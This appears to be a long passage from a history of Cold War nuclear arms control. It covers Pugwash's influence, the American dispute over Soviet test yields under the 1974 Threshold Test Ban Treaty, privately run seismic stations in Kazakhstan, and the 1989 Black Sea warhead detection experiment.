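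Krige's comparison goes too far in one respect, because Western participants could criticise their governments in public and keep their jobs, and many did. By contrast, after Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968, the Czechoslovak group begged the committee not to discuss the invasion at the 1969 conference. The committee refused, and the group's participation ended bitterly.

State control limited what Soviet scientists could say, but it also gave the talks much of their value. Evangelista has called this the "paradox of state strength". American physicists could say anything but competed with hundreds of other voices for their government's attention, while a Soviet physicist whom the state trusted could say much less in public but had a far better chance of being heard by the few people who made decisions. An independent Soviet delegation, had one been possible, could have told the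 Americans more about what its members thought but would have had less influence in Moscow. The talks depended on a few people of high standing, such as Artsimovich, who could disagree with official policy and remain trusted.

Participants often repeated their governments' positions even without formal instructions. At Baden in 1959 they argued angrily about the deadlock in the test ban talks, a few months before Fisk's and Fedorov's teams failed to agree at Geneva. Rotblat attributed some of the mistrust to ignorance of how each country handled reports of official negotiations. Kraft and Sachse conclude that Pugwash was always both a link between the blocs and a place where they clashed.

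Mark Kramer, who edits the *Journal of Cold War Studies*, published a special issue on the history of Pugwash in 2018. He used a third of his introductory note to attack the goal of a world without nuclear weapons as "deeply misguided", along with the organisations that pursued it. This criticism does not fit the missile defence talks, which assumed that both sides would keep enough nuclear weapons to retaliate. Japanese members complained about that assumption in the 1960s because they wanted abolition and thought that relying on nuclear weapons to prevent war came close to betraying the 1955 manifesto.

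### Participants' claims and the archives

Participants have made large claims for Pugwash's influence on arms control. Rotblat wrote that during the Cold War it worked mainly to prevent nuclear war and halt the arms race, which meant reaching agreement on treaties such as the 1963 test ban. In its newsletter, Pugwash (1964) had "little doubt" about the origin of a 1962 Soviet proposal to let each side keep a minimum deterrent during disarmament. Pugwash seems to credit discussions among scientists, though its wording could also refer to the official disarmament conference in Geneva. Barth wrote that Pugwash produced new ideas that shaped foreign policy, especially before the 1963 treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

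The claim that Pugwash contributed to the 1963 treaty is weak if it refers to verification, because the Western draft predated the London conference and the final text had no monitoring provisions. The claim is stronger for fallout, on which Rotblat had contradicted the American authorities. Public alarm about fallout was one reason governments wanted to stop testing in the atmosphere, and Pugwash scientists helped publicize the danger. But newspapers, doctors and large protest movements did too, and no historian has separated their effects.

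Kraft and colleagues think Pugwash arguably influenced the climate of opinion in which governments decide, and may have influenced decisions directly. The evidence for either is thin, partly because members preferred to talk in person or by telephone and the committee's minutes are often little more than an agenda. The private notes on the 1962 conferences went to a limited audience, and only in May 1963. This secrecy let people speak freely but makes it difficult to find out what they said. Kubbig (1998), who studied sources that nobody had examined systematically, describes the scientists as icebreakers and finds that the conferences were valuable as a forum but had limits.

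At the second Pugwash conference, in Canada in 1958, Szilard asked Soviet scientists to help Edward Teller's mother and sister leave Hungary. Sachse reports that the Kremlin arranged it. Teller was the leading opponent of a test ban and unsympathetic to Pugwash. Moscow gave up almost nothing by agreeing, so the episode is weak evidence about arms control, but it shows that a private conversation at Pugwash could reach the Soviet leadership and lead to a decision.

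Pugwash was not the only unofficial route. Norman Cousins, an American editor, carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev from October 1962 to August 1963, and Khrushchev complained to him about inspections. Without Pugwash, some messages, such as an offer of three inspections, would probably have travelled by other means. The repeated technical discussions between specialists from both sides would have been harder to replace, because persuading a sceptical physicist that a defensive weapon is dangerous could take several years.

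Kraft and Sachse suggest judging Pugwash partly by how long it has lasted. It held its most recent conference in Hiroshima in November 2025, eighty years after the bombing. Its survival shows that scientists and officials still find the meetings worth attending, but not that the meetings change government policy. The talks on missile defence are better evidence of influence on policy, because scientists on one side changed their minds and their government later signed a treaty that followed the argument they had come to accept.

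## The dispute over the size of Soviet tests, 1974-1990

On 3 July 1974, two years after the treaty on missile defences, Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited each underground nuclear weapon test to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Nobody doubted that seismologists could detect and identify explosions that large, but measuring their yield was difficult. Because the data were uncertain, Americans argued for more than a decade about whether the Soviet Union was exceeding the limit.

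Seismology had little to do with the choice of 150 kilotons. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that the director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had recommended 75, and that Nixon proposed 100 when he arrived in Moscow. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger then learned overnight that the Secretary of Defense insisted on at least 150, and raised the figure before the Soviets replied. Stations outside the Soviet Union could have monitored any of the three limits, but 150 kilotons interfered least with the American weapons programme. The limit did not take effect until 31 March 1976, so both sides had almost two years to test larger warheads.

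The negotiators expected some error. They agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. They also agreed that each side would give the other geological data and the yields of two tests from each distinct testing area, which seismologists could have used to calibrate their formulas for the other side's sites. But the exchange depended on ratification. President Carter withdrew the treaty from the Senate because he wanted a complete ban and feared that senators would attach conditions that blocked one. President Reagan would not seek ratification until verification improved. The two sides did not exchange the data, which would have improved verification, until June 1988.

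### From a wave to a yield

Estimating the yield of a distant explosion takes three steps.

1. At each station, an analyst finds the largest amplitude *A* in the first few seconds of the P-wave and the duration *T* of one cycle of the wave. The magnitude is *m* = log(*A*/*T*) + *C*, where *C* corrects for distance.
2. The analyst averages the magnitudes from many stations, because local geology strengthens the wave at some and weakens it at others. Single readings typically scatter by 0.3 to 0.4 of a unit, or 0.10 to 0.15 after a correction for each station.
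3. The analyst converts the average into a yield *Y* with the formula *m* = *a* + *b* log *Y* + a correction for test-site bias.

The United States had fitted *a* and *b* mainly to its own explosions in Nevada and to French ones in the Sahara. The Office of Technology Assessment, which gave Congress technical advice, explains in *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988) why the formula misled analysts about Soviet tests. Nevada is geologically active, and the rock deep beneath the test site is unusually hot and possibly partly molten, so it absorbs much of a P-wave's energy. The main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in eastern Kazakhstan, lies on old, cold, solid rock that transmits the wave strongly.

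American analysts had seen the effect in 1965, when the United States exploded an 80-kiloton device called Longshot on the Alaskan island of Amchitka, which also has cooler rock beneath it. The Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

Formulas that seismologists have since published for the two sites show the size of the problem. At Balapan, the part of the Semipalatinsk site that the Soviet Union used for its largest tests after 1976, the relation is

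*m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y*

and for Nevada it is

*m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log *Y*

A 150-kiloton test at Balapan has a magnitude of about 6.08 (4.45 + 0.75 log 150). An analyst who applied the Nevada formula, 3.92 + 0.81 log *Y*, to that magnitude would estimate a yield of roughly 470 kilotons. The same explosion in Nevada would have a magnitude of only about 5.68, so the right correction at this yield is 0.40 magnitude units. Each error of 0.1 in the correction changes the estimated yield by about a third.

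| Correction the analyst subtracts | Estimated yield of a 150-kiloton test at Balapan |
|---|---|
| None | 470 kt |
| 0.20, the official American value from 1977 | 265 kt |
| 0.35 | 175 kt |
| 0.40 | 150 kt |
| 0.45 | 130 kt |

The government's own values of *a* and *b* were secret, so these figures illustrate the error and do not reproduce the official estimates.

The estimates also had random scatter, in addition to the bias. In the 1970s American officials put the uncertainty at a "factor of two", meaning that if a test really was 150 kilotons, 95 percent of estimates would fall between 75 and 300, and about half between 118 and 190. So even with a perfect correction for bias, half of all tests at exactly the limit would appear to exceed it. With a correction of 0.20, about 95 percent would.

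A state cannot rely on random error to hide repeated violations, because the error varies from test to test. If analysts correct properly for test-site bias and their estimates are uncertain by a factor of two, a 200-kiloton test has about one chance in five of appearing to be within the limit. If the errors are independent, the chance that five such tests would all pass is about one in 3,000. Test-site bias acts in the same direction every time, so averaging more tests does not remove it. If analysts correct for it too little, the results look like a persistent pattern of violations.

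### The correction of 1977

The Air Force Technical Applications Center, whose predecessor had supplied Bethe's panel with data, began reporting Soviet tests well above the 150-kiloton limit as soon as it took effect in 1976. The Carter administration protested privately, and the Soviet government rejected the complaint. In 1977 the centre's scientific review panel agreed unanimously that the estimates needed a correction for bias. But it recommended only about half the correction that the seismic data suggested, because it wanted to be fairly sure of not underestimating a Soviet test.

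A monitoring agency can reasonably prefer false alarms to missed violations when deciding what to investigate. The low correction did more harm when officials used the resulting estimates to decide whether the Soviet Union had broken the treaty.

Better evidence had been available for years. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, point to research from the early 1970s, done inside the Defense Department and cleared for publication, that had demonstrated the bias. Evernden, a geophysicist at the US Geological Survey, had done some of it himself, so he was defending his own findings when he wrote that officials had fixed the correction "by bureaucratic fiat". But several separate methods supported him:

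- Surface waves travel through the crust and largely avoid the hot rock below. Without a correction for bias, P-waves gave Soviet yields three to four times larger than surface waves did.
- Hot rock slows P-waves as well as weakening them. Arrival times at Semipalatinsk implied a correction of about 0.45, the same value that the surface waves gave.
- Without a correction, early Soviet underground tests seemed to cluster at 80 to 112 kilotons, with none between 10 and 14. American designers had done much of their early testing at low yields, partly to develop the small nuclear device that sets off a hydrogen bomb. A correction of 0.35 or more made the two programmes look alike.

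The comparison of test programmes is the weakest of these arguments because it assumes that Soviet designers worked much as American ones did, whereas the other two depend only on how waves travel.

Critics of the treaty distrusted the correction. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, published in 1984, argued that the Carter administration had introduced it to avoid confronting Moscow, and so had turned apparent 300-kiloton violations into legal tests. The evidence for the bias was older than the treaty, though it is fair to be wary when a government revises a formula just after it has produced an awkward result. Longshot took place in 1965, and Evernden and his colleague John Filson published their demonstration of the bias in 1971.

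### The charge of "likely" violation

In January 1984 Reagan sent Congress a report on Soviet compliance with arms control agreements. In it, the administration described the evidence on nuclear tests as ambiguous and admitted that it had been "unable to reach a definitive conclusion", but still found that a number of tests were a "likely violation" of the 1974 treaty (Reagan Library, 1984). It repeated the charge until 1988.

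The accusers also pointed to a rise in the size of the largest tests. Just after the limit took effect, the largest tests in Kazakhstan had a magnitude of about 5.8. Within a few years the largest were at 6.2, which implies roughly a threefold rise in yield. If the first tests were already at 150 kilotons, the later ones were far over the limit, but nobody outside the Soviet Union knew that the first tests were that large. The Office of Technology Assessment noted a similar rise in the two years before the treaty took effect, and suggested that the Soviet Union might have moved its larger tests to Kazakhstan from Novaya Zemlya, its Arctic site.

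Some of the strongest testimony against the charge of Soviet cheating came from Livermore, the weapons laboratory where Teller had led the opposition to a test ban. Its internal studies had found no evidence of cheating, as its director told Congress in 1985. In 1987 the head of its treaty verification programme testified that the pattern of Soviet yields was consistent with a 150-kiloton limit. Livermore had an interest in continued testing, so it had little reason to excuse the Soviet Union.

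Seismologists who rejected the charge still disagreed about the size of the largest tests. Lynn Sykes and his colleagues at Columbia University used a correction of 0.35 and estimated that the six largest at Semipalatinsk between 1976 and 1986 averaged about 150 kilotons. Evernden and Marsh used 0.45, which by itself lowers the estimates, but because their other assumptions differed, they still got about 175 kilotons for a similar group. They suspected remaining errors in the seismology and saw no military advantage in testing at 175 kilotons instead of 150. A few tests may therefore have slightly exceeded the 150-kiloton limit, a possibility the treaty covered by allowing for unintended breaches. The evidence did not support deliberate testing at two or three times the limit.

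By June 1988 the administration was defending its finding on different grounds. The director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency told a House committee that the United States could not yet verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt. "That is why we say that it is likely the Soviets are violating", he said. This reasoning treats poor evidence of compliance as evidence of a violation, so a state could be found in violation because its rival's instruments were inaccurate.

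### The case for measuring at the site

From 1983 the Reagan administration pressed to measure yields close to the explosion. It preferred a method called CORRTEX (Continuous Reflectometry for Radius versus Time Experiments). Engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the one holding the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. The shock wave crushes the cable and short-circuits it at a point that moves upward as the shock spreads. Instruments at the surface record how fast this point moves. A larger explosion drives a faster shock wave, so engineers can calculate the yield from the speed if they know the properties of the rock.

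The administration had a good argument for using CORRTEX. Better seismology alone could not remove the doubt about test-site bias, because the most direct check was an explosion in Kazakhstan whose true yield both sides accepted. The 1974 treaty provided for the Soviet Union to supply yields but gave the United States no independent means of checking them, and many experts doubted the value of unchecked figures. CORRTEX measures the shock within metres of the bomb, before it passes through the deep rock that caused the dispute. In 1985 the administration also invited Soviet experts to measure a Nevada test with any instruments they considered necessary, according to a March 1986 statement (Reagan Library, 1986).

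The case for using CORRTEX on every large test was weaker. Officials described its error as a factor of 1.3, but that figure rested on four experiments in Nevada and applied only above 50 kilotons and in familiar rock. A one-metre mistake in the distance between bomb and cable changes a 150-kiloton estimate by about 50 kilotons. The estimate also depends on which part of the recording analysts use. For Piledriver, a 62-kiloton American test in granite, one stretch gives an average of 110 kilotons, and a slightly shorter stretch gives 60. Analysts knew which to use because they had experience with that rock. CORRTEX also needs advance notice and the host's cooperation, so it cannot detect a secret test.

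Van der Vink and Paine charge that this limitation was part of the attraction. In their account, officials who wanted to keep testing presented the uncertainty of seismology in the worst light and used the long argument over high yields to delay a complete ban. Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a test estimated at 150 kilotons might "with 95 percent probability" have a yield as high as 300. The chance that a 300-kiloton explosion would produce an estimate of 150 or less was under one in 40. In 1987 the White House also rejected a proposal from members of Congress for 12 government seismic stations in the Soviet Union, although its officials complained that seismologists had no data from there.

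Their best evidence of motive is an article by Frank Gaffney, who had been a senior Pentagon official for arms control. In September 1988, soon after leaving the government, he wrote that the more time people spent on irrelevant monitoring techniques, "the easier it will be to stave off demands" for a complete ban. Gaffney was describing the thinking of colleagues who shared his opposition to a ban, so his article does not show that everyone who favoured CORRTEX agreed.

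Van der Vink and Paine both had a stake in the dispute. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group that supported a test ban, and van der Vink had directed the congressional study that the administration attacked. They make a persuasive case that some officials wanted delay, but that does not settle whether CORRTEX was more accurate than seismology. By 1988 there was evidence on that question.

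### The 1988 assessment and the joint experiment

Three congressional committees had asked the Office of Technology Assessment to study seismic monitoring. The study's advisory panel included a former director of the CIA, scientists from Livermore and Los Alamos, and academic seismologists such as Sykes. The office reported in May 1988 that the "factor of two" reflected old practice and understated what seismologists could do. They could also estimate yields from surface waves and from Lg waves, which travel trapped in the Earth's crust. Combining the measurements reduces the total random error because their individual random errors are largely independent.

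| Method | Uncertainty factor at 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|
| P-waves alone, at Nevada | 1.45 |
| Lg waves alone, at Nevada | 1.74 |
| Seismic moment (a measure from surface waves), at Nevada | 2.13 |
| All three combined, at Nevada | 1.33 |
| All three combined, at the Soviet site without calibration | 1.5 to 1.6 |
| All three combined, at the Soviet site after calibration | 1.3 |
| CORRTEX, above 50 kilotons | 1.3 |

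Measuring one or two Soviet explosions on site would therefore let seismologists estimate the size of later tests from a distance as accurately as CORRTEX. The office also found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had best estimates above the 150-kiloton limit, depending on the method. When it applied the same method to American tests, about as many appeared to exceed the limit. It concluded that the Soviet record was consistent with compliance.

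Administration witnesses told a House committee in June that the study was flawed. The committee asked for technical evidence and received none, and its chairman wrote in a foreword to the published hearing that the charges were unsubstantiated.

At their Washington summit in December 1987, the two governments had agreed to measure one explosion at each other's test site. The White House statement kept by the American Presidency Project explains that this Joint Verification Experiment would let each side try its preferred technique, so that both treaties on the 150-kiloton limit could be ratified. (The second, signed in 1976, covered explosions for civil engineering.)

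CORRTEX measured the yield of the first shot, in Nevada, at about 155 to 163 kilotons, which taken at face value was an American violation of the 150-kiloton limit. The Soviet news agency reported that distant Soviet seismic instruments had measured 140. American officials insisted that the yield was under the limit, and they were probably right, since the excess was well within the method's 30 percent error. Seismologists had been asking for the same allowance for measurement error in judging Soviet tests.

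The second shot took place at Semipalatinsk on 14 September 1988. Sykes and Ekstrom, in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, combined P-waves and surface waves using existing formulas and got 113 kilotons, very close to the on-site measurements. Ringdal and Marshall (1989), in *Yield determination of Soviet underground nuclear explosions*, got 113 to 117 kilotons by calibrating the site with a single Soviet explosion of 1965 that had dug a reservoir. They took its yield to be 111 kilotons from published descriptions of the crater, and a 10 percent error in that figure would have shifted all their estimates by 10 percent. The 1988 shot could not establish the yield of every earlier test, but a formula with no bias correction would have been wrong about it by a factor of about three.

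Few people outside government could examine the full results. Cochran (1990), in *Comments Regarding Monitoring and Security Aspects of the Verification Protocols*, complained to the Senate on behalf of the NRDC that the administration still kept the measurements secret, along with the yields of five earlier Soviet tests, although Moscow did not object to their release. Outsiders did get some data in 1989, when a Soviet journal published the yields of a number of past explosions. Seismologists had Lg-wave records from Norway for four of them, and all four fell within the 30 percent error the administration claimed for CORRTEX.

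The George H. W. Bush administration dropped the word "likely" in February 1990 and reported only that "past evidence suggested" some tests had exceeded the limit. New verification rules for the two treaties gave on-site and seismic measurement equal standing and named three stations inside the Soviet Union for American use. By then, NRDC scientists had shown that Moscow would accept foreign seismic stations near its test site. The Senate approved both treaties unanimously on 25 September 1990. The Soviet Union held its last nuclear test a month later, before either treaty came into force.

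## Privately run monitoring and joint field experiments, 1986-1989

While the two governments argued over the size of Soviet tests, the environmental group NRDC put seismometers around the Soviet test site. It wanted to demonstrate that such checks were possible rather than just argue that they were. Seismologists had long calculated what stations inside the Soviet Union would record, but they had no way to know whether the Soviet government would let foreigners install them or what it would insist on hiding. A demonstration can show this, but only for one place and on terms the host has accepted.

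### The agreement of May 1986

Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985 and suspended nuclear testing that August. He asked Reagan to do the same, and in December he offered some on-site verification if the United States joined the moratorium. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Offer to Open Test Sites* reported that Washington rejected that condition. One reason the administration gave for continuing to test was that nobody could verify a ban.

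Several people had the idea of private monitoring at about the same time. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) gives the participants' account. An international organisation of parliamentarians asked Charles Archambeau, a seismologist at the University of Colorado, to design a system for checking a moratorium, and he proposed clusters of stations around the test sites. At a conference in Copenhagen in October 1985, Evgeny Velikhov, a fusion physicist and vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, suggested a non-governmental laboratory to detect explosions, saying "We do not need anyone's permission to make it". Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the NRDC, independently developed a similar plan and presented it in Moscow on 22 May 1986, at a workshop that Velikhov had organised with the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel.

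Velikhov needed permission, and he got it within six days. On 28 May he signed an agreement with the NRDC's chairman, Adrian DeWind, for jointly staffed stations near the main test site in each country. He got permission quickly because he was close to Gorbachev, having travelled to Britain with him in December 1984 and become a close adviser. Von Hippel (2013) says the Americans who dealt with Velikhov in 1983 and 1984 had not known this. The Soviet Ministry of Defence and the ministry that built the country's nuclear weapons both opposed agreements with the United States on monitoring tests, according to *The Soviet-American project to monitor underground nuclear tests* (Amramina and Pilipenko, 2018). Given that opposition, a scientist without Velikhov's access would probably not have got permission.

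The NRDC had about a month to get started. It raised roughly $1 million in three weeks, mostly from foundations, and obtained an export licence in little more than a week. DeWind's connections in the Reagan administration helped. Archambeau persuaded Jonathan Berger and James Brune of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California to equip and send a team.

### The stations around Semipalatinsk

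The first station began operating at Karkaralinsk on 9 July 1986, and by the end of August there were two more, at Bayanaul and Karasu. Each was about 200 kilometres from the test site. The Americans began with borrowed instruments on the surface. Soviet crews then drilled holes 70 to 100 metres deep in granite, where it was quieter, for more sensitive seismometers. Cochran (1987), in *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project*, describes pairs of American seismologists taking turns to run the stations with Soviet colleagues.

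The new instruments recorded vibrations of up to 100 hertz (cycles per second), a much higher frequency than seismologists normally used to study distant earthquakes. Explosions produce relatively more high-frequency waves than earthquakes do, which helps to tell them apart and makes it harder to hide a test behind an earthquake. In September 1979, instruments in Norway recorded a distant earthquake at the same time as a Soviet test of about half a kiloton. The earthquake dominates the record at 1.2 to 3.2 hertz, but the explosion stands out as a sharp peak at 3.2 to 5.2 hertz. High frequencies also help detect decoupled tests. When the United States exploded a device in the Mississippi salt cavity in 1966, the cavity weakened waves of 10 to 30 hertz much less than lower-frequency waves.

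The Soviet Union resumed testing on 26 February 1987 and then required the stations to shut down around each test. A military officer flew to each station a few days beforehand to seal the instruments, and an officer returned the day after so the team could restart them. Transport was so slow that the stations were off about half the time in the first two months.

Cochran argued that this did little harm, because the stations were meant to show that nobody could test in secret, and the Soviet government was now formally notifying the NRDC of tests, which it had never announced before. His argument applies only to announced tests. The stations could not measure the yields of the Soviet explosions Washington was complaining about, and a monitoring system that the host can switch off at will would not satisfy a suspicious government. The stations could still record American tests in Nevada.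 A P-wave loses the same share of its energy in either direction along a path, so those records helped seismologists correct for the difference between the two sites.

### Three explosions in September 1987

Because the stations were off during nuclear tests, the scientists needed their own explosions. In the first week of September 1987, fourteen Americans and their Soviet counterparts set off three buried chemical charges of 10, 20 and 10 tons. Ten tons is one fifteen-thousandth of the 150-kiloton treaty limit. Cochran (1989), in *The US National Resources Defense Council/Soviet Academy of Sciences Nuclear Test Ban*, says the explosions were meant to show how sensitive the stations were, to measure how well high-frequency waves travelled in the region, and to study how chemical explosions, nuclear explosions and earthquakes differ.

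Given, Tarasov and colleagues (1990) analysed seismic signals recorded 156 to 637 kilometres from their source in *High-frequency seismic observations in eastern Kazakhstan, USSR*. At best, the signal was 400 times as strong as the background noise. At about 250 kilometres it was still twice the noise at 50 hertz, but beyond 600 kilometres it reached that level only up to about 14 hertz. The first 10-ton explosion had a magnitude of between 2.8 and 3.3, depending on the formula. The yield formula for the Balapan part of the Soviet site gives 2.95, though it was based on much larger explosions.

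An earthquake south of New Zealand happened to provide a further test. Its waves appear in the same record as those of a 10-ton explosion 255 kilometres away, and the Office of Technology Assessment printed the record to show that both were clear. Amramina and Pilipenko may be describing the same earthquake when they write that the recorder began to move two minutes before a scheduled explosion, and many of those watching thought the charge had gone off early. An American seismologist recognised a distant earthquake at a glance, and the explosion's waves arrived about 25 seconds after the firing time. Amramina and Pilipenko call the device nuclear, but this is probably a mistake, because the Soviet authorities shut the stations down for nuclear tests. The 25-second delay also fits the chemical explosions, since waves in the crust take about that long to travel 156 kilometres.

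The results show that stations a few hundred kilometres from a test site can detect very small explosions there. In 1966 the United States measured a cavity reducing an explosion's seismic signal by a factor of about 70. At that factor, a 0.7-kiloton nuclear device in a cavity would make roughly the same signal as 10 tons in solid rock. Detecting a signal of that size would not have identified its cause. Mines and quarries also set off large chemical charges, and the Office of Technology Assessment found that routine seismic methods could not tell some of them from a small muffled nuclear test. To address this, it suggested limits on industrial explosions and options for inspection.

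Three stations around one known site also reveal little about the rest of a vast country. Archambeau and two colleagues had calculated that 40 high-frequency stations, 25 of them inside the Soviet Union, could monitor a one-kiloton limit even if a cheat fully muffled the explosion. The Kazakh data were consistent with their assumptions, but in 1988 seismologists still disagreed about how far those assumptions applied elsewhere. The companion stations in Nevada gave reason for caution, because background noise there was about the same but signals above one hertz from similar explosions were much weaker relative to the noise.

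Seismologists learned less from the experiments than the public did. Participating seismologists told Amramina and Pilipenko that specialists already knew most of the results. In 1985, an array in Norway had recorded a quarter-kiloton Soviet test from 3,800 kilometres away, with a signal about 30 times the noise. The new data made estimates more precise, and the explosions in the experiments let politicians see the method work.

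### Washington, Nevada and Congress

The US government was divided about the project. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, criticised it in public, while the NRDC reported quiet help from others in the executive branch. The NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) describes the group as an "honest broker" willing to hand the project over to the government. The NRDC was not neutral, since it was campaigning for a test ban, and Cochran listed the project's first aim as demonstrating that verification was no obstacle to one. But the stations used standard scientific instruments, the scientists published their results jointly with Soviet colleagues, and the congressional study assessed them.

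The Reagan administration made the return visit to Nevada difficult. In September 1986 the NRDC invited five Soviet seismologists to choose station sites. The administration said they could visit the sites only if they first watched a nuclear explosion at the test site and a demonstration of CORRTEX, the on-site method of measuring yield that Reagan wanted Moscow to accept. The Soviet government refused this condition, saying these seismologists were the wrong people for the task. In November the seismologists spent their permitted seven days in California, choosing sites from slides, rock samples and geological maps. Velikhov invited experts from the American weapons laboratories to Moscow in February 1987 to discuss CORRTEX and seismic methods together, but they did not go.

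Cochran complained that American scientists had more freedom to do research in the Soviet Union than Soviet scientists had in the United States. That was true of this project but not in general. The administration reasonably wanted Soviet experts to examine CORRTEX, and had been asking them to since April 1986. Its tactics were a poor way to achieve this, because seismologists could not judge the method on their government's behalf.

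By April 1988 the Nevada network was complete, with stations at Nelson and Troy Canyon in Nevada and at Deep Springs in California. Soviet seismologists took part, and the scientists tested the stations with three 10-ton explosions. The Soviet team installed its own digital recording system next to the American one at Deep Springs. A 1986 report by the team's institute had judged the American equipment clearly ahead in technology and readiness, so the project also pushed Soviet seismologists to modernise.

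Congress responded faster than the administration. On 8 August 1986, a month after the first station opened, the House of Representatives voted to cut off money for all but the smallest nuclear tests for a year, the first binding moratorium it had adopted. The NRDC credits the project with persuading moderate members, including Les Aspin, that Soviet attitudes to verification were changing. One direct link was Christopher Paine, a congressional aide who had attended the Moscow workshop and then worked on the measure with its sponsor, Edward Markey. But the House might have passed something similar without the project, because the campaign to freeze the arms race had been strong since 1982 and the Soviet moratorium was already a year old.

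The House dropped the measure in negotiations with the Senate, days before Reagan met Gorbachev in Iceland that October. A moratorium became law six years later, in October 1992, along with an instruction to negotiate a complete ban. By then the Soviet Union no longer existed. The stations had weakened one argument against a ban, but the end of the Cold War probably did more to change senators' votes.

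Three members of the House watched one of the 1987 explosions in Kazakhstan. Velikhov then took them to the disputed radar near Krasnoyarsk. The visitors saw that it was not hardened against nearby nuclear explosions and that its design implied a wavelength too long for directing a missile defence. They concluded that it was an early-warning radar, less threatening than Washington had feared but still illegal in that location.

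### Whether the project served Soviet propaganda

Critics could fairly say that Moscow allowed the project because it helped the Soviet campaign for a test ban. In the Heritage Foundation's *Why the U.S. Must Test Nuclear Weapons*, Frank Gaffney, then a Pentagon official, called a moratorium a long-standing theme of Soviet arms control propaganda. The timing supports him. The newspaper report *Soviets to monitor U.S. nuclear tests on site* describes Velikhov and Cochran speaking to reporters in July 1986, just after Gorbachev had met an international group of scientists who wanted him to extend the moratorium. The openness was also selective, since Soviet censors were still cutting articles about alleged treaty violations out of Western journals, even articles that defended the Soviet Union.

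A Soviet propaganda motive would not make the seismic data unreliable, because American seismologists chose the instruments, ran them with Soviet colleagues and could examine the data themselves. The motive matters more for predicting whether Moscow would have kept accepting foreign stations when they became inconvenient, and the evidence on this is mixed. The stations stayed after the moratorium ended, when they had lost much of their propaganda value, but the Soviet military sealed them whenever there was a test to record. By 1989 an American university consortium had four modern digital stations inside the Soviet Union, and Hansen (1989) found their recordings of recent Soviet nuclear tests excellent.

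The project could not show how the Soviet government would treat inspectors investigating a suspected violation. The NRDC wanted a test ban and doubted that the Soviet Union had broken the 150-kiloton limit, so the Soviet hosts had little to fear from the group. A harder case would have been a Pentagon demand to visit the source of an unexplained signal.

### A warhead on the *Slava*

In the spring of 1988, on a flight home from Nevada, Velikhov and Cochran decided to test whether radiation detectors could find nuclear weapons on ships. Negotiations on long-range weapons were stuck over cruise missiles launched from the sea. The Soviet Union wanted to limit the nuclear-armed ones. The United States, which was ahead in deploying them, replied that nobody could verify a limit, and its navy refused to let Soviet inspectors aboard or to reveal which ships carried nuclear weapons. The two governments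 had agreed at their December 1987 summit to hold joint experiments on verification, but they had not held any.

Scientists also disagreed about how far away detectors could find warheads. Cochran (2011) reports in *The Black Sea Experiment* that the head of a Soviet geochemistry institute claimed a range of kilometres. *Detecting nuclear warheads* (Fetter, Frolov and colleagues, 1990), a joint study by American and Soviet physicists, put the range at tens of metres for an unshielded warhead containing kilograms of ordinary weapons plutonium or uranium-238.

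On 5 July 1989 the scientists boarded the cruiser *Slava* off Yalta. The Soviet navy had removed all the ship's cruise missiles except one, which had a nuclear warhead. Yuli Khariton, who directed a Soviet weapons laboratory, later told von Hippel that Gorbachev had ordered the use of the warhead in the experiment over Khariton's strenuous objections. A KGB officer limited the Americans to ten minutes of measurement, but Cochran and Steve Fetter, a physicist at the University of Maryland, added time for set-up and calibration and collected about 24 minutes of data.

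| Detector | Position | Result |
|---|---|---|
| American germanium gamma-ray detector | On the launch tube, about 70 cm from the centre of the warhead | Identified uranium-235 and plutonium-239 |
| Soviet neutron detectors | In helicopters flying past | Detected the warhead up to 76 m away |
| Soviet sodium iodide detector | On a vessel alongside | Detected the ship but not the warhead |
| Soviet gamma-ray telescope | On shore | Detected nothing, though the Soviet team said it had worked from 12 m away in port |

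The germanium detector can identify materials precisely because each radioactive isotope emits gamma rays of particular energies. Fetter and von Hippel (1990), in *The Black Sea Experiment*, report peaks at 186 thousand electronvolts for uranium-235 and at 375 and 414 for plutonium-239. A peak at 2,614 showed that some of the uranium had been through a reactor. The detector works only at close range. Fetter, Cochran and colleagues (1990), in *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead*, estimated that it could have identified the materials from about four metres.

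The helicopters detected neutrons from another plutonium isotope, which splits spontaneously. At 76 metres they recorded about one neutron a second from the warhead. Radiation weakens with the square of the distance, so at one kilometre the same detectors would have recorded about one every three minutes, even if the air absorbed none. The claim of kilometre ranges was therefore wrong for these instruments. Months later Soviet scientists told Cochran that the helicopters had been spying on American ships and could count unshielded warheads on deck to within one. If so, the Soviet navy had already been using a method that the United States said could not support a treaty.

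The experiment showed that detectors could find an unshielded warhead when the host disclosed its location. The scientists were not asked to distinguish a nuclear missile from conventional ones, and finding nothing would not have proved a ship free of nuclear weapons. Navy representatives argued beforehand that a country could cheat by shielding warheads, hiding them below deck or keeping them on land until a crisis, and the scientists agreed that shielding could defeat their detectors. Cochran (1989), in *Black Sea Experiment Only a Start*, therefore proposed combining methods. Detectors on shore would fire neutrons at missiles to check them before loading, inspectors would seal the launchers, and teams with passive detectors could make surprise visits.

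The measurements also tested how much a host would give away. Fetter and Cochran concluded that the data revealed nothing sensitive about the warhead's design, but Russian weapons laboratories disagreed. Cochran later heard that scientists at Livermore had compared the spectrum with a library of American designs and worked out that the warhead was a two-stage weapon using highly enriched uranium. He thought this harmless, but it shows that a rival's weapons designers could learn more from the data than the people who collected it. His remedy was an instrument that records only whether certain peaks in the spectrum are present.

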